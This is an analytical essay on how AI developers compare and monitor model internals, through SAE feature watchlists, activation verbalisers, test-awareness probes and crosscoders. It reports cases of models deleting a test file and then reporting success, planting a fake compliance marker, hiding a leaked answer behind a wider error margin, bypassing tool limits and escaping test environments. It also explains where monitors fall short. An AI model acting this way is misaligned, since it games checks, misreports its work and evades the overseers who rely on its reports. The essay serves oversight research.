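To build the watchlist, Anthropic starts from concepts that worry it: reward hacking, unsafe behaviour, deception, evaluation awareness and distress. An automated pipeline builds contrasting pairs of texts for each concept, which Anthropic uses to find the matching SAE features. Staff also add features they noticed while investigating individual transcripts.

At intervals during post-training, the pipeline samples transcripts and records the highest activation that each listed feature reaches in each one. For feature $i$ and transcript $T$, this is

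$$M_i(T)=\max_{t\in T} f_i(t)$$

The pipeline flags the transcript if $M_i(T)$ is in the 99th percentile for that feature on a separate calibration set. Claude then groups the flagged transcripts and discards groups where the feature fired for an uninteresting reason, such as the model reading about deception or writing a dishonest character's lines. Staff read the most worrying of the remaining transcripts.

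If the training transcripts resemble the calibration set, each feature flags 1% of them at this threshold, whether or not anything is wrong. Twenty unrelated features would together flag $1-0.99^{20}$, or about 18%, of all transcripts, and a hundred would flag 63%. Anthropic does not say how many features are on its list, but the method must rely heavily on Claude's sorting, for which Anthropic reports no error rate.

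Using the peak makes rare events visible. A hidden trigger that fires on one token in 10,000 would barely change the average, but it would stand out under this rule if someone had put the feature on the list.

Anthropic says it sometimes fixed training problems that the monitoring had exposed. It reported no such fixes from its three open comparisons, none of which led it to change the model it was about to release. It never used the activations themselves as a training signal. A model penalised for activating a deception feature might learn to deceive without activating it.

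### One flagged episode: the emptied files

During training, Mythos Preview had to make a code change that involved deleting some files, but a bug in the scenario left it without a tool to delete them. In its visible text, the model planned to overwrite the files with empty content, and it did so. This was a valid solution, and most readers of the transcript would probably have considered it a harmless workaround.

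While the model considered this plan, a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active. Anthropic worries less about the files than about what the model learns from the episode. If the model treats the missing tool as a restriction, represents getting round it as wrong, and is then rewarded for doing so, training may teach it that breaking rules is rewarded. That lesson could spread to other behavior, as happened when OpenAI trained models on bad advice about cars. The text alone could not have raised this concern, because it would have been much the same if the model had not represented emptying the files as wrong.

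This finding rests on a single feature label. A feature that responds to stories about guilt might also respond to the destruction of somebody's work, whether or not the model sees a rule against it. Anthropic reports no steering experiment on this episode. The finding is a good reason to repair the scenario, which would take little effort, but it is not strong evidence of how the model understood its own action.

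In two other flagged episodes, the visible actions were suspicious on their own. In one, the model searched the computer for files describing how its work would be scored. In the other, a browser task, it opened an application launcher to run commands outside the tools it had. Features for "strategic manipulation" and "security bypass" picked out these transcripts, but a monitor that read the commands could also have caught them.

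### Putting activations into words

Anthropic also used an activation verbaliser, its new name for the activation oracle it had built for Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* explains how the training works. The verbaliser $V$ turns an activation $h$ into a passage of text, and a second model, the reconstructor $R$, tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone. According to Dubach, in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, both models start as copies of the one under study. Training them together makes this error small:

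$$\lVert h-R(V(h))\rVert^2$$

This objective does not test whether the text is true. It rewards any wording that helps the reconstructor, and it does not penalise invented details that the reconstructor ignores. Anthropic therefore trusts a concept only when the descriptions mention it consistently, especially across several tokens. This is a reasonable guard against random errors but a weaker one against systematic errors, because tokens in the same transcript share a context and a wrong guess on one may recur on the next.

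The verbaliser was most useful for suggesting why the model had done something odd. In one training task, Mythos Preview used macros even though the instructions ruled out macros, Python and scripts, and it put an unused variable, `No_macro_used=True`, at the top of its script. The script showed the contradiction, but not whether it came from carelessness or an attempt to fool an automatic check. The verbaliser's output described the variable as a trick and as a "compliance marker" meant for potential checkers, though the model had written nothing about grading. Anthropic did not test whether this hidden reasoning caused the behaviour.

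In another task, the model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its fix broke a sixth test, so it deleted that test's file, reasoning that removing a file is different from modifying one. It then reported success without mentioning the deletion. About 10% of the verbaliser's descriptions referred to a grader. The system prompt mentioned rewards, so some of these descriptions may reflect the prompt rather than any reasoning about a grader.

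In this episode, the SAE showed a feature for knowingly breaking rules but none for awareness of a grader. Anthropic suspects that the SAE's dictionary was too small to have learned one. If so, neither a watchlist nor an open comparison based on that dictionary would have detected the model's reasoning about graders.

A model's internals can also count in its favour. In an internal coding session, an early version of Mythos Preview had instructions not to read database records that contained the answer to its task. It ran a search that was too broad, and the results included the answer. No worrying features were active when the model wrote the search, which supports the view that this was an accident. Features for cheating and for having privileged information became active only once the answer appeared. The model then submitted the leaked value and widened its stated margin of error to avoid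 suspicion. It explained this in its written reasoning, so the cover-up was visible without interpretability tools.

### A comparison that could not explain the change

Early versions of Mythos Preview sometimes took destructive actions in Anthropic's own coding sessions, such as deleting files nobody had asked them to delete. To find out why, Anthropic cut off real transcripts just before the destructive action and had the model continue them many times. Anthropic then steered the model with SAE features and vectors for emotions and personality traits.

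Steering the model towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made it pause to think less often and act destructively more often. Steering it towards frustration, paranoia, or traits such as "cautious" and "perfectionist" had the opposite effect. An auditor might expect the reverse, and one who monitored only unpleasant emotions would have missed the emotions that increased destructive actions here.

Anthropic then compared the pretrained and trained models on the same text. Most emotion vectors were about equally active in both, but the vectors for careful, rigorous traits were more active in the trained model. This suggests that post-training may have taught the model to think before acting. However, the test measured only a few chosen vectors, so it could not have detected other changes.

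An output-level comparison gave more definite results. Anthropic collected transcripts of misconduct by the trained model, cut them off before the misconduct, and had both the trained and pretrained models continue them. Cheating on tasks and overeagerness were more common in the trained model, while deception and destructive actions were modestly less common. Two biases complicate all of these comparisons. Anthropic chose situations in which a trained model had already misbehaved, which tends to inflate the trained model's rates. But a pretrained model tends to continue in the style of the text it is given, so any hint of misconduct in the opening could have inflated its rates too.

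Anthropic tried to trace these changes in behaviour to particular features and largely failed. The features that strongly affected behaviour when steered were not clearly the ones whose activation had shifted most. Wang et al. and Vetter et al. had encountered the same problem in deliberately damaged models, but Mythos Preview is a production model.

Anthropic's other difficulty is more fundamental. The effect of a given feature often changed during post-training. Suppose a feature's contribution to some behaviour is its activation $f_i$ times an effect $c_i$. The change between versions is then

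$$c_i^{\text{new}}f_i^{\text{new}}-c_i^{\text{old}}f_i^{\text{old}}$$

If a feature's activation is 2 in both versions but its effect rises from 0.1 to 0.3, its contribution rises from 0.2 to 0.6. A ranking by activation gives this feature a difference of zero. To find it, an auditor would have to steer both versions with every feature that might matter, which takes far more work than subtracting two averages.

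In some cases, Anthropic used a plain text search for key phrases and commands to find training examples that had directly reinforced the unwanted behaviour. It concludes that such examples may explain at least some of the changes better than any general internal mechanism does.

### When a worrying feature makes a model more careful

Even when a feature drives behaviour, the direction of its effect may not be clear from its label. In one session, Mythos Preview lacked the credentials to sign a code change and tried to extract them from the memory of another running program. A feature for "unsafe and risky code" was active at several points. When Anthropic subtracted the feature, the model stopped looking for credentials and went about the task in ordinary ways. Amplifying the feature also stopped the search, but the model then flagged the task as unsafe and refused it.

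Anthropic thinks such features represent both the forbidden act and the idea that it is bad. A feature can make the model consider the act when weakly active and refuse when strongly active. In some other settings, moderate amplification increased misconduct before refusals became dominant at higher strengths.

This complicates every ranked list from the earlier audits. If a feature for risky code rises between two snapshots, the new model may be more reckless or better at noticing recklessness. It also weakens Anthropic's reading of Sonnet 4.5, which treated a fall in features for misaligned characters as a sign of better alignment. The fall could also mean that the model had become slower to recognise misaligned conduct. Only steering or behavioural tests can distinguish between these explanations.

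### Watchlist or open comparison?

A watchlist scales well because the pipeline checks only a short list of features. It can run throughout training on the tasks the model is learning from, whereas an auditor who compares snapshots has to choose prompts. It measures how active a feature is as well as how much that activity has changed, so it can detect a fault that two versions share. Its major weakness is that it can catch only the problems someone has thought to list. Nobody would have listed a feature for goblins before OpenAI's users complained about them, and a watchlist would have missed the rise of the spiritual-content feature in Opus 4.6.

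The watchlist grows with experience. Anthropic discovered answer thrashing in Opus 4.6 through summaries of training transcripts, and it reports that distress features on the watchlist picked out the same problem in Opus 4.8. However, a fault can be added in this way only after some other method has found it.

These strengths and weaknesses come from two separate choices: which features to look at, and whether to use their peaks or their averages. An open comparison could also use peaks. An auditor could record every feature's highest activation in each transcript for two snapshots, then list the features that reach new highs. The obstacle is the number of false leads. The Opus 4.5 dictionary has three million features, so if chance alone produced a new high in one feature in a thousand, the list would have 3,000 false entries. Claude already sorts flagged transcripts, so automated sorting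 might make this manageable, but Anthropic has not reported trying it.

Anthropic says its systems flagged the second half of Sonnet 5's training run as unhealthy. The model answered fewer factual questions correctly than any of the models Anthropic compared it with, and Anthropic says the problems in training may be partly responsible. Comparing a snapshot from before the problems with the final model could have shown whether anything else had changed, but Anthropic reports no such comparison.

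For Opus 4.8, Anthropic also tried working in the other direction, starting with transcripts that other methods had flagged for bad behaviour. A Claude-based investigator used tools for examining the model's internals to look for conflicts with its stated reasoning. In one case, a user asked for a description of an image that was not there. The model invented one and never acknowledged in its reasoning that the image was missing, although a "missing attachment" feature was active. In another case, a "not legitimate" feature was active as the model dropped a correct claim because the user had objected. Behavioural testing can establish that both answers were false, but the internals also suggest that the model had the information it needed to know this.

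### Recognising tests without mentioning them

For Opus 4.6, Anthropic had not reported how often its oracle found test awareness in ordinary use, so nobody could judge how often it raised false alarms. Anthropic did report this for Mythos Preview. In audits that did not openly mention evaluation, it found signs of awareness, mostly unverbalised, in 7.6% of the model's turns and ambiguous signs in another 9.4%. In 465 real coding sessions with about 2,700 turns, it found signs in seven turns, or roughly 0.3%.

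The contrast makes it unlikely that the verbaliser was mentioning tests at random. But audits deal with shutdowns, crimes and crises, while the real sessions were ordinary programming, so the subject matter may explain some of the gap. Anthropic acknowledges that false signs could be more common in high-stakes real use. In one audit, a simulated customer of a credit union hinted at suicidal thoughts, and the model gently offered crisis-line details. In its written reasoning, the model treated the user as a person in distress, while the verbaliser described an assistant being marked against a rubric. There are no control sessions with real people in crisis to show what the verbaliser would have written about them.

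Anthropic also built a probe from contrasting prompts, but found it noisy and only weakly correlated with the verbaliser's verdicts.

Inhibiting the models' recognition of tests again made their conduct moderately worse, but the kind of misconduct changed over the year. In Mythos Preview, the largest increase was in cooperation with misuse, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception. *I Read All 232 Pages of the Opus 4.7 System Card* (2026) reports that deception increased more in Opus 4.7 than in recent earlier models. In Opus 4.8, Anthropic found particularly large increases in deception, important omissions, and cooperation with misuse. The steered model often identified a problem in its reasoning but left it out of its final answer.

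Anthropic tentatively suggests that recognising a test makes Opus 4.8 somewhat more honest and thorough. But the steering also measurably degraded the model's output, and a model impaired in this way might well raise a concern in its reasoning and then lose track of it before answering. Control vectors unrelated to testing shifted behaviour in the same direction, but by less. The omissions are therefore weaker evidence than a coherent lie would be.

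Opus 4.8 also mentioned tests more than its recent predecessors did. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on the system card, notes that results from Petri, an auditing tool, suggested the opposite, but that Anthropic seemed confident those results were wrong.

### Can Sonnet 5 tell tests from real use?

The detailed results in the Sonnet 5 card support a narrower claim than Anthropic's summary, which says that the model's internal representations appear "largely able to distinguish evaluations from real usage". Anthropic compared three kinds of audit with real coding sessions, both by using probes on the model's activations and by asking the model how likely each transcript was to be a test. The score was the chance that a random audit transcript ranked as more test-like than a random real one, so 50% means no ability to tell them apart.

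| Kind of audit | Probes on internals | Asking the model |
|---|---|---|
| Invented scenario, simulated tools | Tells them apart best | Tells them apart best |
| Invented scenario, real coding environment | Less well | Cannot tell them apart |
| Scenario built from a real session | Cannot tell them apart | Better than for invented scenarios in a real environment |

The two methods disagree about scenarios built from real sessions, and Anthropic attributes this to the baseline. It compared those scenarios with the original sessions, in which Sonnet 5 had not written the replies. The probes rated these original sessions as more test-like than Sonnet 5's own real sessions, while the model rated them as less test-like. The probes' failure may therefore reflect the unusual baseline as well as the realism of the scenarios.

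Even so, building audits from real sessions seems to help. In Opus 4.8, these audits triggered the probes less than any other kind Anthropic tried. About 30% of them scored no higher than the median real session, compared with the 50% expected if the probes could not separate the two. But there may be no real sessions to copy for the most dangerous situations.

Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5, a more capable model, were about equally aware of being tested, as measured by probes. Sonnet 5 mentioned testing in about 6% of audit transcripts, significantly more than earlier models. Anthropic measured only the finished model, so these results don't show whether training increased its awareness.

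### Reasoning about the grader

A model in training may also reason about how its work will be scored, and aim for the score instead of the task. Anthropic took tens of thousands of episodes from Opus 4.8's training, had a verbaliser describe 50 random tokens from each, and had Claude check the descriptions for reasoning about a grader. In about 5% of episodes, Claude found such reasoning even though neither the prompt nor the model's own text had mentioned grading. In 0.5% of all episodes, the model seemed to be adapting its behaviour to exploit the grader.

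The 5% figure is uncertain for the same reason as the Opus 4.6 estimate. If one description is enough to flag an episode, and 50 tokens are checked in each, a verbaliser that was wrong on one token in 1,000 could produce the whole figure. Other experiments give Anthropic some confidence that the signal is not wholly invented, but it does not trust the exact rate. The figure could also be too low, since 50 tokens are a small part of a long episode.

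For Mythos 5, Anthropic tracked grader awareness over time and found that it increased during training but was lower in deployment settings than in training. Steering against it in coding environments changed how the model communicated. Tracking one concern over time combines a watchlist with a comparison of versions. It can show that a known concern is growing, which the Sonnet 5 measurements could not, but it cannot reveal an unknown one.

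### Did any comparison warn of the 2026 incidents?

In 2026 Anthropic disclosed incidents in which its models had misbehaved during cybersecurity testing, including agents that escaped their test environments. In its August risk report, it raised its estimate of alignment risk, the risk that a model behaves in ways Anthropic did not intend, from "very low" to "low". In the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic attributes the change to greater uncertainty after these disclosures and does not mention an earlier warning from a comparison of model internals. As late as 24 July, it had reported that Opus 5 showed no new concerning alignment properties.

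Monitoring had picked up related behaviour months earlier. In one of the episodes from Mythos Preview's training, the model got round the limits of its tools while a "security bypass" feature was active. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless actions to reach a user's goals, and that its internals showed awareness that these actions were transgressive. These findings suggested a general willingness to cross boundaries, which Anthropic's staff had also seen in their own coding sessions, but did not indicate that an agent would leave a test environment.

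An open comparison might not have done better. In a cybersecurity test, the model is supposed to find and exploit weaknesses, so features for bypassing security should be highly active even when it behaves as intended. Their activity would probably also rise between snapshots as the model became more skilled. Whether an attack is permitted depends on which computer the model is attacking, and a log of its network connections records that directly.

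## Gemini revisions: internal features against reading the outputs

Reading what two models write takes fewer resources than comparing their internals, and anyone who can send prompts to both models can do it. An internal comparison is worth the extra effort only if it finds things that reading would miss. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, published in February 2026, Elias Kempf, Simon Schrodi and colleagues partly tested whether it does by comparing a method based on SAE features with one in which a language model reads pairs of answers. The models tested included two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

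The researchers ran the SAE on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B as it processed Gemini's answers. Both methods therefore compare Gemini's outputs, without access to its internals. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, funded the work, which was not an audit by Google. The researchers used versions of Gemini that were already available to the public.

### Two ways to compare a thousand answers

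Kempf and colleagues took 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots, and had both versions answer each one. The text-reading method then works as follows:

1. Gemini 2.5 Flash reads each pair of answers and lists the differences, noting which version shows each one more strongly.
2. A program removes the versions' names, so that "A is wordier" and "B is wordier" land in the same group, and then groups similar descriptions.
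3. Gemini 2.5 Flash sums up each group as a single hypothesis, such as "provides short and concise answers".
4. The hypothesis is credited to whichever version most descriptions in the group had named. If that version had less than 65% of them, the group is dropped.

The SAE method follows a design that Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*:

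1. Llama processes each prompt and answer, and an SAE with 65,536 features converts its activations into feature strengths.
2. For each version, a program counts the answers in which a feature fires at least once.
3. The features with the largest differences between the two counts become candidates.
4. Gemini 2.5 Flash relabels the candidates and turns them into 40 hypotheses.

Jiang and colleagues had given Llama only the answers. Kempf and colleagues added the prompts, because the meaning of "Yes, you should do it" depends on whether the question was about helping a friend or hurting one.

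### Scoring the hypotheses

To check whether a hypothesis held beyond the original prompts, the researchers collected pairs of answers to 500 new ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash acted as judge. It saw each pair in random order, without knowing which version the hypothesis was about, and decided which answer fitted better or that the hypothesis did not apply. If it picked the expected version $R$ times and the other version $W$ times in $n$ pairs, then

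$$\text{frequency}=\frac{R+W}{n}\qquad\qquad\text{accuracy}=\frac{R}{R+W}$$

Random picks would give an accuracy of about 50%. Jiang and colleagues had used a single score instead, which in this notation is roughly

$$\frac{R-W}{n}=\text{frequency}\times(2\times\text{accuracy}-1)$$

This score combines how often a hypothesis applies with how often it is right when it does, which an auditor would want to keep separate. A hypothesis that applies to 10% of pairs and is always right scores 0.1, the same as one that applies to every pair and is right 55% of the time. Yet the first might describe a rare and dangerous behavior, while the second is barely better than chance.

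Three other language models also rated each hypothesis from 1 to 5 for how interesting it would be if true and for how abstract it was. The acceptance rate was the share of hypotheses that the judge confirmed on the original 1,000 prompts. The text-reading method usually had a higher acceptance rate, perhaps partly because the model that noticed the differences also judged the hypotheses, though the SAE method used the same model for its labels.

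### What had changed in Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite

Kempf and colleagues compared the stable version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with a preview from September 2025. Both methods showed that the preview formatted its answers more heavily, a change they describe as previously undocumented. They confirmed the change by searching the answers for formatting symbols. The share of answers with a table had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%, and the share with typeset equations from 5.2% to 11.1%.

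| More common in the preview | Text-reading method: accuracy, frequency | SAE method: accuracy, frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Tables | 96.5%, 11.4% | 95.7%, 9.2% |
| Headings and clear sections | 70.0%, 87.4% | 78.7%, 72.4% |
| Mathematical notation | Found only indirectly | 78.7%, 18.8% |

The two methods produced different descriptions of the same change. The text-reading method produced the description that the preview "uses tables to present organized and structured information", while the SAE method found more pipe and hyphen characters, the symbols that draw a table in plain text. The raters scored the first description 3.0 for abstraction and the second 1.33, and gave both the lowest possible score for interest.

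Kempf and colleagues conclude that the two methods perform about equally well overall and that the text-reading method gives more abstract descriptions. But on the Gemini revisions, the SAE hypotheses averaged 72.3% accuracy, compared with 63.4% for those from the text-reading method. Both figures are well below the averages of over 87% on models with deliberately trained faults, so neither method was very reliable on the one pair that resembled a real update.

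None of the differences the researchers describe between the Gemini versions is relevant to safety. Formatting also made up much of the lists when Anthropic compared the internals of Claude Sonnet 4.5, so reading the outputs does not avoid that problem.

The researchers also tried another method that, like logit diff amplification, uses token probabilities. They found the points in an answer where the two versions disagreed most about the next token, then had each version continue from there 20 times. This mainly turned up more formatting differences, such as whether equations were enclosed in single or double dollar signs.

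### One planted fault found, another missed

The researchers also tested both methods on two open models with known faults. One was a version of Qwen 2.5 7B that had become broadly misaligned after training on risky financial advice. Both methods detected the harmful advice. The text-reading method's description of it was right every time it applied, but it applied to only 3.4% of the new prompts. Only the text-reading method showed that the altered model's answers were much shorter, averaging 68 tokens compared with the original's 496.

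The other was a version of Gemma 2 9B trained to assume, without saying so, that the user is a woman. Both methods missed this assumption and found only side effects of the training, such as shorter and more repetitive answers. An auditor would have learned that something had gone wrong, but not what the model had been trained to do.

Kempf and colleagues then checked whether the answers had shown the assumption in the first place. Only 57 of the 1,000 prompts seemed likely to bring it out. They drew 200 answers to each of these from both models, and fewer than 7% assumed a female user, with no significant difference between the models. A larger set of 513 suitable prompts gave the same result. The training had worked, since the altered model did show the assumption on prompts such as "What should I wear to a wedding?", but it had almost no detectable effect on answers to ordinary requests.

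### What the comparison leaves untested

These results weaken the case for using an SAE to summarise differences that are already visible in text, but they don't settle it, because Jiang and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion with much the same tool. Their SAE found larger differences than two text-reading methods did, and cost between a half and an eighth as much. They used the combined score and weaker text-reading methods, which may explain the disagreement about quality. The lower cost could still matter to someone comparing many models, because the SAE has to process each model's answers only once.

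The method can also detect odd side effects. When Jiang and colleagues compared a language model with a version trained to handle images as well, they used the SAE to find that the newer model sometimes inserted a stray "nobody" into its answers. But the SAE may lack some of the features that matter most in a safety audit. About 4,000 of its features had no description, and they suggest this may be because Goodfire, which published the SAE, had removed many harmful features.

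Neither study tests whether an internal comparison can detect a change that does not show in the model's outputs. Kempf and colleagues think that access to the models' internals could plausibly have revealed the hidden assumption about gender. A separate study of narrow fine-tuning makes this credible. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared the activations of the original and fine-tuned models on the first few tokens of random text. The differences indicated what the fine-tuning had been about, even though the text was unrelated to it.

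A direct test would be to compare the internals of the two Gemma models on the same 1,000 prompts, then give the ranked features to someone who did not know about the fault. Outsiders could do this because Gemma's weights, the numbers a model learns in training, are public, but only Google could run the same test on Gemini.

### When the two models share no ancestor

Anthropic's pre-release comparisons all involved versions of one model, so a single SAE could process them. Using one SAE is harder when a developer trains a new model from scratch. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B represents each token with 2,880 numbers per layer and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B uses 4,096, so one list can't be subtracted from the other. Even if the lists were the same length, a given direction would mean different things in the two models.

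The models may also split text into tokens differently, so that "1989" is a single token in one and "198" and "9" in another. Jiralerspong and Bricken, working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, wrote a program that extends the shorter piece until both pieces cover the same text, then pairs the activations on their final tokens. It aligned over 99% of sample texts.

They then trained crosscoders on the paired activations. A standard crosscoder tends to learn features that both models share. In a comparison of Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B, for example, even the 500 features most biased towards Llama had an average relative norm of 0.89, while a fully exclusive feature would have a relative norm of 1.

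Their dedicated feature crosscoder divides the dictionary in advance. It sets aside 5% of the 131,072 features for model A, 5% for model B, and leaves the rest to be shared. If $A$, $B$ and $S$ are the three sets, the reconstructions are

$$\hat{x}^A=\sum_{i\in A\cup S} f_i\,d_i^A\qquad\qquad\hat{x}^B=\sum_{i\in B\cup S} f_i\,d_i^B$$

with offsets left out. A feature in $A$ plays no part in reconstructing model B, so training cannot pull it towards a compromise between the two.

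Jiralerspong and Bricken tested the design on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, of which 102 belonged to only one model. It recovered more of those 102 than a standard crosscoder did, but it usually also wrongly labelled more features as exclusive. They consider this a worthwhile tradeoff for a safety audit, since later checks can rule out false leads but can't recover missed ones.

The division sets aside 6,554 features for each model no matter how similar the two models are, so the number of exclusive features does not measure how much they differ.

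### What the dedicated features turned up

The researchers made two comparisons and followed up features whose labels suggested a concern. The main findings were these:

| Pair | Feature | When amplified | When suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B | Chinese Communist Party alignment (Qwen) | Gives strongly pro-government answers | Answers a question about Tiananmen Square that it normally refuses |
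| Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B | American exceptionalism (Llama) | Asserts American superiority | No clear effect |
| GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | Copyright refusal (GPT-OSS) | Refuses to give a sandwich recipe, citing copyright | Attempts song lyrics but mostly makes them up |
| GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | Chinese Communist Party alignment (DeepSeek) | Gives strongly pro-government answers | Gives a less censored account |

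The second Party-alignment feature is weaker confirmation than it looks, because DeepSeek built that model on Qwen3 8B.

To check that a feature was exclusive to one model, the researchers trained a separate linear map from that model's activations to the other's. They used it to translate the feature, steered both models and had Claude rate how similar the effects were. All the features in the table got the top score for exclusivity. In a further test on 30 prompts, the Party-alignment feature strongly changed Qwen's answers and barely affected Llama's. This means that Llama has no single matching direction that produces the same behaviour, though it may still encode information about the Party's positions.

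Only the copyright feature surprised Jiralerspong and Bricken, since earlier research had led them to expect political differences. All these behaviours are easy to see in the models' answers once someone asks about Tiananmen Square or requests song lyrics. The crosscoder identified these topics as ones to ask about. It was trained on ordinary web pages and chats, without prompts chosen to provoke censorship or refusals. A text comparison on a thousand everyday requests might include no question that reveals these behaviours, but nobody has yet tested this by running both approaches on the same pair of models.

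### How far an auditor could rely on it

Because most of the exclusive features reflect no meaningful difference in behaviour, Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend using the method for screening, followed by steering and other tests. Training each crosscoder took about a day on one processor, but labelling the features took around 500,000 queries to Claude Opus 4.1 for each comparison.

The results also vary from run to run. In five runs on Llama and Qwen, with different random starting points or numbers of exclusive features, the broad Party-alignment feature appeared every time and the American exceptionalism feature four times. Narrower features, such as one for the Party's position on Taiwan, appeared in only two or three. If a feature has a 40% chance of appearing in each independent run, it has a 64% chance of appearing at least once in two runs and a 92% chance in five. An auditor should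 therefore train several crosscoders before treating the absence of a feature as evidence.

Later work has not clearly confirmed that the dedicated design is better. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) compared it with standard crosscoders by steering two models towards correct tool use. The dedicated version had a smaller unwanted effect on the second model (6.1 percentage points against 8.9), but the difference could easily be due to chance. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compared a conventional model with a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each token. The crosscoder's features did not separate clearly into shared and exclusive groups.

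If the method holds up, an auditor could compare a newly built model with the trusted one it replaces, or with an open model from another company. Jiralerspong and Bricken also translated a direction for sycophancy in Llama through the shared part of the dictionary and used it to make Qwen sycophantic. A developer might transfer a watchlist of known concerns to a new model in the same way, instead of rebuilding it.

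The crosscoder may be the wrong tool for comparing two versions of one model. In preliminary trials on base models and their fine-tuned versions, Jiralerspong and Bricken encountered "mirror features", a problem earlier researchers had also encountered. Anthropic said in March 2026 that it had not yet applied the method to frontier models.

### What other developers have made public

Google DeepMind has the expertise to compare Gemini's internals, but its safety team has largely moved away from SAEs. Shah and Farquhar (2026) explain in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that the team tried SAEs on a range of practical tasks and got mostly negative results. The team now uses probes on Gemini's activations to help detect misuse, which means monitoring a single model rather than comparing models.

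The team has also investigated "model diffing agents", which give safety researchers quick feedback on how their techniques change a model's behaviour and have already helped several projects. Shah and Farquhar do not say whether the agents examine internals or only outputs. They also describe no audit in which Google compared the internals of two Gemini releases, but their summary is short and may have left one out.

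Google DeepMind's interpretability team has published behavioural comparisons of Gemini models. It gave the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers), then compared them with the production models, which had gone through further training such as reinforcement learning. Scores were very similar on tests of alignment dilemmas, refusals and cheating at programming, and on 50,000 anonymised user prompts. This suggests that an auditor looking for the source of Gemini's safety behaviour should compare snapshots from before and after supervised fine-tuning. The later training may still have changed other behaviours, because the team looked only for those it had chosen in advance.

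According to a reader's comment on *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, Gemini 3.1 showed more reasoning related to scheming than versions 3.0 and 2.5. The commenter asks whether the newer model is less well aligned or just better at spotting opportunities to scheme. Counting passages of scheming-related reasoning cannot answer that, but comparing the models' internals might help.

Google's release documents address misalignment. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers four areas of dangerous capability and an "exploratory approach" to misalignment. Shah and Farquhar say this assessment drew on tests of the model's reasoning ability and on analysis of how readable its written reasoning is. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a separate alignment assessment, whose topics include cheating and overreach.

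xAI, the developer of Grok, also describes its testing in terms of behaviour. In xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), the company says that it assesses safety by measuring behaviour related to malicious use and loss of control. For an earlier model, xAI's *Grok 4 Fast model card* (2025) discloses that all the reported evaluations used a near-final snapshot, not the released model. A comparison of those two versions would be a natural check on whether the results still applied at release.

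There is less public evidence about Meta. Fortune reported that Meta's model card for Llama 4, which AI safety experts had criticised, was about as short as Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It is unclear whether Meta, or Chinese developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, compare the internals of model versions before release. All three publish the weights of some models, so outsiders can compare those models' internals afterwards, as Jiralerspong and Bricken did.
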